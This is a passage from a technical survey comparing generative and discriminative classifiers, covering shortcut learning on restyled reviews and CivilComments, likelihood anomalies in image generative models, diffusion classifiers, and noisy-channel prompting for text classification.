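### Film reviews in two styles

The text experiments compare BERT, an encoder that reads a text in both directions, with GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from the ones before it. Kasa and colleagues took sentences from film reviews and had Claude rewrite them in either Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In the training data with the strongest correlation between style and sentiment, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in mock-Shakespearean English. At test time the styles were random.

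As the correlation strengthened, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy fell further behind BERT's. At 90/10 it was close to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. Both models had an overall accuracy of about 90%.

That overall figure is odd. If styles are random, each combination of style and sentiment should make up about a quarter of the test reviews, so a classifier that fails completely on one combination can't score above 75%. The 90% probably comes from reviews that keep the training correlation. A classifier that used only style would score 90% on those reviews and 0% on its worst group, which is almost exactly GPT-2's result. BERT's 27% is also poor.

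Kasa and colleagues considered whether GPT-2 might just be bad at Shakespearean English. They point out that this would hurt performance on positive and negative Shakespearean reviews alike, while the drop they measured was specific to reviews whose style conflicts with their sentiment. They also acknowledge that BERT and GPT-2 differ in size, attention and pretraining, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the training objective. The gap appeared at every model size, including in models trained from scratch, but each text result comes from a single random seed.

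The two-peaks argument does not apply to GPT-2, which can give any probability to any next word. But GPT-2 may still count the same evidence repeatedly, as naive Bayes did when it counted one foot twice. Style affects nearly every word of a review, although it should count only once. After "'tis a thrilling yarn", the style is obvious, and the label should have no further influence on how probable the next archaic word is. If each later archaic word still adds 0.1 to the model's log-odds for the negative label, 30 such words add 3, more than the 2.2 that the style should add in total.

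### Putting the label last

Kasa and colleagues also tested what they call pseudo-generative classifiers, which train on the whole sequence of text and label but predict the label in one step.

In the GPT-2 version, the label comes after the text. The training loss covers every word and then the label, which corresponds to splitting the joint probability differently:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

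A purely generative classifier uses log p(y) + log p(x|y) instead. When the label comes last, the classifier processes the comment once, rather than once per label, and compares the probabilities of each possible label being the next token.

The other version is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. During training the label is always hidden, along with other tokens, and at test time only the label is hidden. In an earlier comparison, from 2025, Kasa and colleagues explain that this objective approximates a pseudo-likelihood, built from the probability of each token given all the others. They call such models pseudo-generative because neither version directly models p(x|y).

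The worst-group accuracies on CivilComments were as follows. The first three columns are models trained from scratch.

| Method | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last (pseudo-generative) | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
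| Masked model (pseudo-generative) | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

Kasa and colleagues describe the smallest generative model's 0.0% as a complete failure on the hardest group, but the model probably failed to learn the task at all. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score was 0.833, which is what a classifier scores by calling every comment harmless when 88.6% of comments are. The smallest masked model has identical scores. Neither model's 0.0% is evidence for or against a shortcut involving identities.

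Both pseudo-generative models beat BERT at the two middle sizes, which suggests that modelling the text is not itself the problem, since they do it too. Unlike the generative classifier, they don't add up a score over every word, so small errors in word probabilities can't accumulate in the same way. But in the 2025 comparison, putting the label last generally did worse than putting it first when training data were scarce. It was also less robust to noise. In 12-layer models trained on all the data, randomly replacing 22.2% of the words was enough to lower the label-last model's F1 score by 10%, compared with 28.9% for the generative model and 32.2% for the discriminative one.

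### Two sets of results on CivilComments

Li and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on CivilComments too. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, for models trained from scratch.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues, 30.3 million | Kasa and colleagues, 120.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 90.6%, 53.3% | 91.7%, 43.3% | 91.9%, 42.2% |
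| Label first | 79.8%, 61.4% | 89.7%, 27.1% | 90.0%, 36.7% |
| Label last | 91.7%, 35.4% | 91.6%, 52.9% | 92.1%, 54.0% |

The ranking by worst-group accuracy is exactly reversed. Pretraining can't explain the reversal, since none of these models was pretrained. Size is also unlikely to explain it, because the generative model of Li and colleagues had 42 million parameters, between the two sizes in the table. Its architecture followed Llama instead of GPT-2, but both are transformers that predict the next word.

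The label-first models differ greatly even on average. Li and colleagues' model gets about a fifth of all comments wrong, while Kasa and colleagues' models are only slightly more accurate than calling every comment harmless. Both papers describe a rule that ignores how rare toxic comments are, yet one model seems to lean towards "toxic" and the others towards "harmless".

The groups' different criteria for choosing models could have widened this difference. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class but gives common classes more weight. Suppose one version of a model gets 96% of harmless comments and 45% of toxic ones right, and another gets 82% and 75% right. The first has the higher weighted F1 (0.90 to 0.84), but the second has the higher class-balanced accuracy (78.5% to 70.5%) and is less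 likely to fail badly on a group of toxic comments.

The balance between the classes has a large effect on this benchmark. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a discriminative model that reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on its worst group. Showing it toxic and harmless comments equally often changed these figures to 89.8% and 69.2%. This improved worst-group accuracy by 13 points without changing the objective or using information about identities.

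The two teams may also have measured different worst groups. Koh and colleagues' benchmark combines each of eight identities with each of the two labels to make 16 overlapping groups. Kasa and colleagues list "jewish" and "homosexual gay or lesbian" where the benchmark has the broader categories of other religions and LGBTQ. This may be part of why Kasa and colleagues' pretrained BERT scored only 44.8% on its worst group, even though its average was slightly higher than that of Koh and colleagues' model.

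None of this explains the label-last results, where the averages are almost the same but the worst-group accuracies differ by more than 17 points, in the opposite direction from that expected from the selection rules. Koh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.6 points between random seeds for their ordinary model, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although models trained from scratch may vary more.

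### Experiments that could settle the question

For the artificial data, the simplest test would be to give MADE a mixture of several Gaussians for each factor and change nothing else. Papamakarios and colleagues already used a version with ten Gaussians per factor. If the two peaks are the problem, minority accuracy should rise towards that of the exact posterior, while the damage from noise features should remain. The reverse test would be to keep MADE as it is and draw the spurious feature in each class from a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as before. MADE would then have the right form, and any remaining gap would have to come from limited data or training.

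Papamakarios and colleagues also describe a check that needs no new training. It subtracts the model's predicted mean from each feature and divides the result by the predicted spread. If the model fits, the resulting values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. With narrow peaks, the best single-Gaussian fit would give values for the positive class's spurious feature in two clusters, near 0.3 and −3. If the values for the noise features also didn't look like draws from a standard Gaussian, the training would be at fault.

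Someone would need to train the label-first and label-last models on CivilComments with the same architecture, several seeds and the benchmark's own 16 groups. Adding a constant to a classifier's log-odds makes it more or less likely to answer "toxic", so varying the constant would trace a curve of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy. If the two sets of label-first results fell on the same curve, they would differ mainly in their thresholds.

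Reporting all 16 accuracies would also help, because a low minimum can simply mean that a model misses toxic comments of every kind. If a model relies on identities, its accuracy on harmless comments varies with the identity mentioned. In one class-balanced model that Koh and colleagues trained, accuracy was 92.6% on harmless comments that mention Christians and 72.2% on those that mention Black people.

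For the rewritten reviews, the useful measurement is how much the label changes the log-probability of each word. If GPT-2 counts the style repeatedly, archaic words late in a review will still favour the negative label, even though the first few have already shown the style.

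## What dominates the likelihood of an image?

Generative training makes the training images as probable as possible, and very little of an image's probability depends on its class. The scale is easiest to see in bits, because a model that gives an image probability p would let a program store it in about −log₂ p bits. At 3 bits per value, a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes

256 × 256 × 3 × 3 ≈ 590,000 bits

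Naming one of 1,000 equally common classes takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits, so knowing the class can save at most about 10 bits, on average, in storing the image. A model that ignored the class could therefore come within 0.002% of the best possible result.

Li and colleagues argue that a generative classifier must eventually learn the core features because it models the whole input. But the pressure to learn them can be very weak. Using a bird's species to predict whether its feet are webbed saves at most one bit on average. If a lake fills half the picture, predicting its ripples just 0.01 bits per value better saves almost 1,000 bits. A model with limited capacity or training time can therefore improve its likelihood far more by learning the ripples.

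### Small errors over large areas

A classifier compares labels for the same image, so any part of the image that is equally probable under every label has no effect on its answer. For example, if the lake takes 400,000 bits to encode under both "gull" and "duck", it doesn't help the classifier choose between them.

Small differences between labels can cause a misclassification when they extend over a large area. Suppose the bird takes up 10% of the picture, and the model uses 0.0005 fewer bits per value for that part under the correct label, "gull", than under "duck". That gives "gull" an advantage of about 10 bits. If the model also uses 0.0001 fewer bits per value for the other 90% under "duck", the background contributes 18 bits in favour of "duck", and the classifier answers "duck" with odds of over 200 to 1.

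Errors that varied independently from one value to the next would mostly cancel. At 0.0001 bits each, they would typically add up to only about 0.04 bits over the whole background. Errors can change the answer only if they are biased in the same direction, as they might be if most of the gulls in the training set stood on beaches. A model would also make such biased errors if it counted the lake as new evidence at every pixel, much as GPT-2 may count archaic words repeatedly.

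### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

Low likelihood under a generative model can be a very unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, although many researchers expected it to work. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. A flow turns an image into simple random noise through reversible steps, which lets researchers calculate the image's exact density.

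A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per value to encode new ones, but only 2.39 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs it had never seen. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits, a thousand times what a label with ten options can carry. Images of a single colour needed only 0.59 bits per value. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10, and averaging five versions of Glow did not correct this. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

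Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have about the same average but less variance. For a restricted kind of flow, an approximate calculation predicted SVHN's higher likelihood from the variances alone. Greying the images, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed that the cause was simplicity. They took random noise, averaged it over larger and larger blocks until the image was one flat colour, and watched the likelihood rise at each step. Across twelve datasets, the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image. They then subtracted that size, L(x), from the number of bits the model needs:

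S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The higher an image's S, the better a general-purpose compressor describes it relative to the trained model. With Glow, the probability that a house number scored as less familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph rose from 8% to 95% after the correction. The correction did much less for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. For these, the probability was 74% with Glow and 54% with the autoregressive model PixelCNN++, and random scoring would give 50%.

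*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) helps explain why simple images score so well by examining the layers of the flows. Each layer predicts some pixels from others, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours whatever the picture shows. A flow trained on pictures of clothing could therefore predict the pixels of handwritten digits very well. Large patches of one colour are easiest to predict, which fits an earlier finding by Ren and colleagues that the background dominates the likelihood. Preventing a layer from using neighbouring pixels does not entirely solve the problem, because layers can also pass information about hidden pixels to one another.

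Forcing the information through a narrow bottleneck made the clothing model assign higher likelihoods to clothing, but a model of celebrity faces still assigned slightly higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. The flows did better when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from a network trained to classify ImageNet images. The models of faces and of house numbers then distinguished unfamiliar data from familiar data almost perfectly, but the CIFAR-10 model ranked a CIFAR-10 photograph above a house number only 73% of the time.

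### High density without many samples

A model can give house numbers a high density yet never generate any, if the region of high density is too small to hold much probability. In a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 standard deviations away, where the density is some 2,200 bits lower. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute the anomaly to this difference between typical samples and points of high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that simpler data can lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, where a high density need not amount to much probability.

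Diffusion models have the same bias. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also gives higher likelihoods to SVHN images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) finds a similar bias towards simple images in a related kind of generator. According to *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), diffusion models give the highest likelihoods to blurry pictures and unnatural cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

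The broadest evidence comes from *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026), which ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of model. The rankings from a diffusion model and PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.89, and both put simple images first. More surprisingly, when the autoregressive model iGPT was trained on a single complex image, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.95 with that of the fully trained model. For PixelCNN++, the correlation after training on one image was only 0.13.

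Lu and colleagues also tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet Glow no longer assigned them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. This result is strong evidence against variance as the main cause, and it fits Kirichenko and colleagues' account better, since even faint noise makes a pixel harder to predict from its neighbours.

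Researchers are still working on corrections. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. This restores the expected order even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, so the stored set must account for much of the effect.

A generative classifier can still choose the right class despite this anomaly. An image's simplicity raises its likelihood under every label, so most of the effect cancels when the classifier compares the labels, much as it does in the subtraction by Serrà and colleagues. The anomaly shows what most of an image's bits encode, and therefore what likelihood training mostly rewards.

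### When the label is worth almost nothing

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, worked out what this means for classification. As in the label-last text models, the loss splits into −log p(x) for the image and −log p(y|x) for the label. If a model assigns equal probability to all C classes, its label loss is log C. For CIFAR-10 that is 3.3 bits per image, or about 0.001 bits per value. A confident mistake can add far more to the loss, so an unsure model loses little by spreading its probability across the classes.

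Their flow, trained on likelihood alone, reached 3.47 bits per value on CIFAR-10 but classified only 56.8% of the images correctly. Versions trained with an added classification loss classified 83% to 84% correctly, at 3.53 to 3.54 bits per value. The better classifiers needed about 200 more bits per image, so choosing between the models by likelihood would have selected the worst classifier.

Even for the good classifiers, an image's likelihood did not indicate whether its label was wrong. A model can assign 99.999% probability to one class out of ten with a log-likelihood gap of only about 20 bits between that class and each of the others. (Fetaya and colleagues put the gap at about 6, which is correct for logarithms to base 10.) The whole image takes about 10,800 bits, and this total varies between images by much more than 20 bits.

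They also blended pairs of images from different classes. A blend of two handwritten digits had a much lower likelihood than either digit. Blends of CIFAR-10 photographs were on average slightly more probable than the real ones, and the blends from 1,179 pairs all passed a likelihood threshold that 21% of real test photographs fail. Blending softens contrast and detail, and simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, which probably explains the CIFAR-10 result.

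The blends also help explain a difference in adversarial robustness. One attack starts from an image of another class and moves towards the target, passing through the region between them. When Fetaya and colleagues adapted this attack to avoid detection by likelihood, it succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on handwritten digits. They also proved that a model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still be open to undetectable attacks on about half its inputs. This is possible because, in many dimensions, a small step can lead from a common region into a tiny one where the model is wrong.

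To find out whether backgrounds were responsible, they replaced the black behind handwritten digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, but the images became much harder to model. With the added classification loss, accuracy was still 98%, but the model again assigned the blends as high a probability as real images. Varied backgrounds thus spoiled the model's ability to recognise odd images but did little harm to its classification. Because the backgrounds were random, the experiment does not test whether a generative classifier relies on a background that goes with the label.

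### What later models changed

The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues and later diffusion classifiers showed that low accuracy was not inevitable. Flows had more difficulty reaching high accuracy. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes, a flow-based classifier reached 51.1%, almost 40 points below the diffusion classifier, even though its developers had trained it partly to classify.

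One likely reason for the improvement is that most newer classifiers do not score raw pixels by their exact likelihood. Latent diffusion compresses the image first, which removes much of the fine detail that dominated the likelihood in pixel models. The weighting of noise levels can help too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels. Equal weights give those levels less influence than the bound does, which may be why classifiers that used equal weights were more accurate on ImageNet.

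Generators still show signs of underusing the label. Developers often use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the label's effect on a generated picture, because pictures sampled without it may not match the label closely. Chen and colleagues found that guidance lowered accuracy when they used the model as a classifier, perhaps because it sharpens part of the distribution but makes likelihood estimates worse elsewhere. Fine-tuning the model to separate right labels from wrong ones improved accuracy, and they suggest that likelihood training had left class information unused, as Fetaya and colleagues had argued.

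### Backgrounds and large objects

Diffusion classifiers still add up errors over the whole picture. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues examined the consequences in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, the source of the earlier comparison between Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP. In that comparison, conflicting backgrounds did much more damage to the diffusion classifier than to OpenCLIP. (The paper's text gives OpenCLIP's drop as about two points, but its own table shows drops of 5.5 and 7.4.)

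Backgrounds could also help classification. When an image generator redrew the background from the name of the object's class, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 97.0% for the diffusion classifier and from 97.5% to 99.6% for OpenCLIP. When it redrew the background from an automatic caption instead, accuracy fell to 85.0% and 94.5%, respectively.

The same study tested the effect of an object's size, using scenes of two to five objects, one of them clearly larger than the rest. The classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. In the easy version, the correct caption named the large object first, and the wrong caption replaced that object. In the hard version, the correct caption named the large object last, and the wrong caption replaced a smaller one.

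| Classifier | Large object changed | Small object changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.3% | 58.5% | 36.8 points |
| OpenCLIP | 99.7% | 76.8% | 22.9 points |

Fathi and colleagues attribute both results to summing errors over the image, which gives large regions more influence. Suppose a spoon covers 2% of a picture and a fork covers 40%. Changing "spoon" to "cup" in the caption might raise the error on the spoon by 20 units per percent of the picture, or 40 units in total. If the change also lowers the error on the fork by 1 unit per percent, the fork's error falls by 40 units, and the two captions have the same total error.

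This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Their maps show how much error each region has under one caption, and the background usually has more than the object. But a large error in a region doesn't affect the choice of caption if it is the same under every caption, because it cancels out. The relevant map would show the difference in error between two captions, as the contrastive maps by Chen and colleagues do for image tokens.

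Removing the background lowered accuracy by ten points, though it should have helped if the background merely drowned out the object. Together with the gain from backgrounds that match the class, this suggests that the classifier also uses the surroundings as evidence about the object. A good model of ordinary photographs would do this too, but the background then acts as a spurious feature and causes errors when the surroundings change.

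OpenCLIP lost almost 23 points on the size test even though it doesn't sum denoising errors, so part of the effect must have another source. The two versions of the test also differ in word order, as well as in the size of the replaced object. Fathi and colleagues attribute the gap to size because word order hardly affected where the error fell under correct captions, but they did not measure accuracy with size and order varied separately.

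### Which object is purple?

Another test in the study seemed to favour the diffusion classifier. Each image contained two objects, such as an orange carrot and a purple aubergine, and the classifier had to choose the colour of one. A classifier that only detects "carrot" and "purple" may choose "a purple carrot". The table shows how often each classifier chose the right attribute and how often it chose the other object's.

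| Attribute | Diffusion, right | Diffusion, other object's | OpenCLIP, right | OpenCLIP, other object's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 21.2% | 64.0% | 11.2% | 86.7% |
| Unnatural colour | 61.5% | 33.9% | 61.9% | 36.1% |
| Part | 11.2% | 16.0% | 9.5% | 60.2% |
| Material | 7.9% | 15.6% | 25.9% | 44.5% |
| Shape | 55.4% | 44.6% | 38.2% | 61.9% |
| Size | 53.3% | 46.7% | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| Temperature | 48.7% | 51.3% | 25.8% | 74.2% |

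The diffusion classifier chose the other object's attribute less often in every row. Fathi and colleagues write that it was also right more often in every category, but their table shows otherwise for material and, by a very small margin, for unnatural colours. For shape, size and temperature, these two kinds of answer add up to about 100%, so the classifier was apparently choosing between two options. Its scores there are close to the 50% expected from guessing, while OpenCLIP's are well below that. The diffusion classifier was therefore misled less often, but it had hardly learned which attribute belonged to which object.

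OpenCLIP was the only discriminative model in these tests, and the background test covered only the 20 classes with the best image quality. OpenCLIP differs from Stable Diffusion 2 in its scoring rule, but also in other ways, including how it learned from images. In a partial repeat with Stable Diffusion 3, accuracy also fell, from 42.1% to 26.7% with conflicting textures and from 75.6% to 48.2% in the size test. But the repeat is a weak check on the texture result, because Stable Diffusion 3 classified only 42% of the original photographs correctly.

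If summed error is the problem, giving the object's pixels more weight should help. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a masked diffusion classifier that does this, on the grounds that errors in the foreground carry more information about the class than errors in the background. Such a classifier must first find the object, and it cannot help when the spurious feature is part of the foreground, as with blond hair and gender in CelebA.

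## Does generative classification work for text?

A generative text classifier also adds up a score over its whole input, one word at a time. The method is much older than diffusion models and comes from speech recognition and translation. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication describes a message that passes through a noisy channel and has to be recovered from the garbled signal at the other end. A speech recogniser treats a sound x as a garbled version of the speaker's words y, and looks for the words that maximise

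p(x|y) p(y)

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second, p(y), is the probability that anyone would say them. "Two gulls" and "too gulls" sound the same, so only p(y) can separate them. Engineers still divide the problem this way. In *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026), a language model scores candidate transcripts of a recording. *LLM-Viterbi* (2026) combines the likelihood of a received signal with a language model's probability for the decoded text.

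In both systems the language model supplies p(y). In classification, y is a label and x is the text, so the language model instead supplies p(x|y), the probability of the text given the label. Researchers often call a model of p(x|y) a channel model and a model of p(y|x) a direct model.

### One review, two prompts

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, illustrate the two directions with a one-line film review, "A three-hour cinema master class." The labels become short verdicts, "It was great." and "It was terrible." The direct method puts the review first and compares the probabilities of the two verdicts coming next. The channel method puts each verdict first and compares the probabilities of the review coming next. Here are invented probabilities for the channel method, with each word as one token:

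| Word | After "It was great." | After "It was terrible." |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| three-hour | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| cinema | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| master | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| class | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The review is three times as probable after "It was great", so if the two labels are equally common, the label "great" has a probability of 75%. "Three-hour" counts against the film, but "master" outweighs it.

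In the direct method, both verdicts begin with "It was", which might have a probability of 0.02 after the review. Suppose the next word is "great" with probability 0.012 and "terrible" with probability 0.016. The scores are then 0.00024 and 0.00032, so the answer is "terrible". But "terrible" may be the more likely word after "It was" even without a review. If the probabilities without a review are 0.004 for "great" and 0.016 for "terrible", the review has tripled the probability of "great" and left that of "terrible" unchanged. Dividing by these baselines changes the answer to "great", again by three to one.

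The two methods agree here because of Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) / p(y) = p(x|y) / p(x)

If the corrected direct score and the channel score come from one consistent joint distribution, they rank the labels identically, because p(x) is the same for every label. A language model's scores need not be consistent in this way, because a review followed by a verdict is a different text from a verdict followed by a review. Still, some of the channel method's advantage over an uncorrected direct method may come from removing a bad p(y).

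*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed a similar correction for a different reason. Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, so "computer" can lose because some of its probability goes to "PC". A channel model avoids this competition because it never predicts the label. The competition is often harmless. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that it cannot change the answer if all the other strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. If "great" has 0.6 and "terrible" has 0.2, the other strings have 0.2 in total, which is less than the gap of 0.4.

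### Recurrent networks and new classes

Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches using LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and keep a running summary. Their discriminative model averages the summaries and predicts the label. Their generative model combines each summary with a learned vector for the label and predicts the next word. One version shares a network between the classes, and another trains a separate network for each. These are their accuracies on the full datasets, which have between 115,000 and 1.4 million training texts:

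| Dataset | Discriminative | Generative, shared | Generative, separate | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 92.1% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Sogou news, 5 topics | 94.9% | 90.3% | 93.5% | 86.3% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 ratings | 92.6% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Yelp reviews, 5 ratings | 59.6% | 52.7% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| DBPedia, 14 kinds of subject | 98.7% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
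| Yahoo questions, 10 topics | 73.7% | 69.3% | 70.5% | 68.7% |

With the full training sets, the discriminative model did better on every dataset. With only 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the shared generative model did better in almost all cases on every dataset except AG News. Ng and Jordan had found the same pattern for naive Bayes and logistic regression, although an LSTM, unlike naive Bayes, does not assume that words are independent.

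Yogatama and colleagues then introduced the classes one at a time, without letting the models revisit earlier ones. On Yahoo, the discriminative model ended at 10.0%, the score a classifier gets by always choosing the same one of ten equally common topics. The separate generative networks scored 70.5%, the same as before, because training on later classes left the earlier networks unchanged, as with the separate image generators of Chen and colleagues. The shared generative model scored 68.5%, but it had the advantage of a language model already trained on unlabelled texts from all the classes, including those not yet introduced.

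In another test, the models trained without examples of one class and were given only a word vector for its name. The discriminative model never predicted that class. The generative model rarely predicted it at first, but improved by training on its own predictions. It then identified 83.3% of the sports stories in AG News, but only 2.3% of the entertainment questions on Yahoo.

Later papers cite Yogatama and colleagues' work as evidence that generative text classifiers are more robust. *Gen-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) cites it when stating that discriminative classifiers may learn shortcuts. But Yogatama and colleagues changed which classes the models were trained on, and none of their tests included a spurious feature.

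### Steadier answers from GPT-2

Min and colleagues tested channel prompting on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, using eleven datasets and 16 labelled examples for each. They repeated the few-shot tests with four wordings of the labels and five samples of examples. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the worst run's accuracy, both averaged over the datasets. "Corrected" means divided by a baseline, as in the film review.

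| Use of the examples | Direct | Direct, corrected | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5%, 34.9% | 50.5%, 43.6% | 52.0%, 47.0% |
| All in one prompt | 38.5%, 29.1% | 48.8%, 36.9% | 58.9%, 50.8% |
| One per prompt, scores multiplied | 41.4%, 31.4% | 55.8%, 43.6% | 57.3%, 49.8% |

Without examples, correcting the direct method gains seven points, and switching to the channel method adds only 1.5 more. With examples, the best channel method leads the best direct one by 3.1 points on average and by 7.2 in the worst case. In their best runs the two are about equal, at 64.8% and 65.7%. The channel method mainly helps here by reducing the damage from a poor choice of wording or examples.

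The channel model's advantage depends on having few training examples, and direct methods did better on the full training sets. With few examples, prompt tuning, which learns a few vectors to place before the text and leaves the network unchanged, averaged 61.7% in the channel version and 48.4% in the direct version. Retraining only the output layer was a better direct method, averaging 57.7%, and it beat channel prompt tuning at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, by 86.3% to 75.5%.

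Min and colleagues also varied the share of negative reviews in the training examples from none to half on two film-review datasets. The skew barely affected channel prompt tuning, which beat fine-tuning the whole network when less than a quarter of the examples were negative. Both datasets are about half negative, so the channel method's assumption that classes are equally common gave it the right p(y). The direct methods learned the wrong p(y) from the skewed examples, and showing them the rarer class more often helped. Bayes' rule predicts this advantage under label shift, and the advantage doesn't require a better model of the text.

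*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) finds a similar problem in twelve models with up to 33 billion parameters. When these models learn from examples in a prompt, their implied p(x|y) is good but their p(y) is inaccurate. Adjusting p(y) raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, by up to 27 points.

### Larger models, and a change of meaning

Kumar and colleagues improved the channel method by describing the text's source as well as its label, as in "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". They also summed the probabilities under up to ten paraphrases of each description. On film reviews, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, reached a macro-F1 of 80.0 with a plain label, 87.1 with the source added, and 91.7 with paraphrases as well. The best corrected direct method without examples reached 75.7.

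The results were more even when a corrected direct method had 8 or 16 labelled examples and the channel method still had none. The channel method won on six of twelve datasets, tied on one and lost on five. Its largest loss was on DBPedia (80.1 to 92.4), where it confused albums, films and written works.

Kumar and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. They excluded instruction-tuned models, the kind most people now use, arguing that these are trained mainly to produce answers and so cannot serve as generative classifiers. Most recent work still predicts the label directly from the text, even when the method is called "generative". *GenCLS++* (2025), for example, uses "generative classifier" to mean a language model that reads the text and writes out the label, which is a model of p(y|x).

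Language models still have the weaknesses that channel prompting was meant to fix. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) finds that minimal prompts often do no better than chance when models write out their answers, while prompts with instructions give consistent results. *CORDIAL* (2026) reports that the most probable label gets an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96 on its benchmarks before recalibration. Neither paper compares direct and channel scoring, so the evidence for using the channel method on current models still comes from much weaker models. If clear instructions already make direct answers consistent, the channel method probably improves stability less now than it did for GPT-2.

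### Transformers trained from scratch

Pretraining complicates these comparisons, because GPT-2 had learned to predict words before it saw any labels. In their 2025 comparison, Kasa and colleagues instead trained transformers from random weights on nine datasets of reviews, tweets and news. They used between 128 examples and the full training set, and networks of 1, 6 or 12 layers. They tested the encoder, the label-first, label-last and masked models, and a text diffusion model, which learns to restore masked words.

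With one layer, every method was close to chance on small samples, and only the discriminative encoder kept improving with more data. With 12 layers, the label-first and diffusion models beat the encoder when data were scarce, but their lead shrank as the data grew. The masked model did best on full datasets. So whether Ng and Jordan's two regimes appear depends on the size of the network.

At test time the diffusion model reads the text and fills in a masked label, so its success on small samples is not evidence for scoring p(x|y). Unequal training may also have lowered the encoder's accuracy. The encoder trained for 30 passes through the data, the label-first model for up to 100, and the diffusion model for 200,000 updates. If the same settings applied to the smallest samples, with 128 examples in batches of 32, the encoder received as few as 120 updates, which is very few for a 12-layer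 network starting from random weights.

Randomly replacing words hurt the 12-layer label-first model slightly more than the encoder, and randomly deleting words hurt it more by a wider margin. On full datasets, the label-first model's F1 score fell by 10% when 37.8% of the words were deleted, while the encoder's fell that far only at 51.1%. The encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at every sample size on five-way film ratings. The label-first model also did worse in the same group's later experiments on shortcuts, which are a different problem from random deletions.

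### Long texts and many labels

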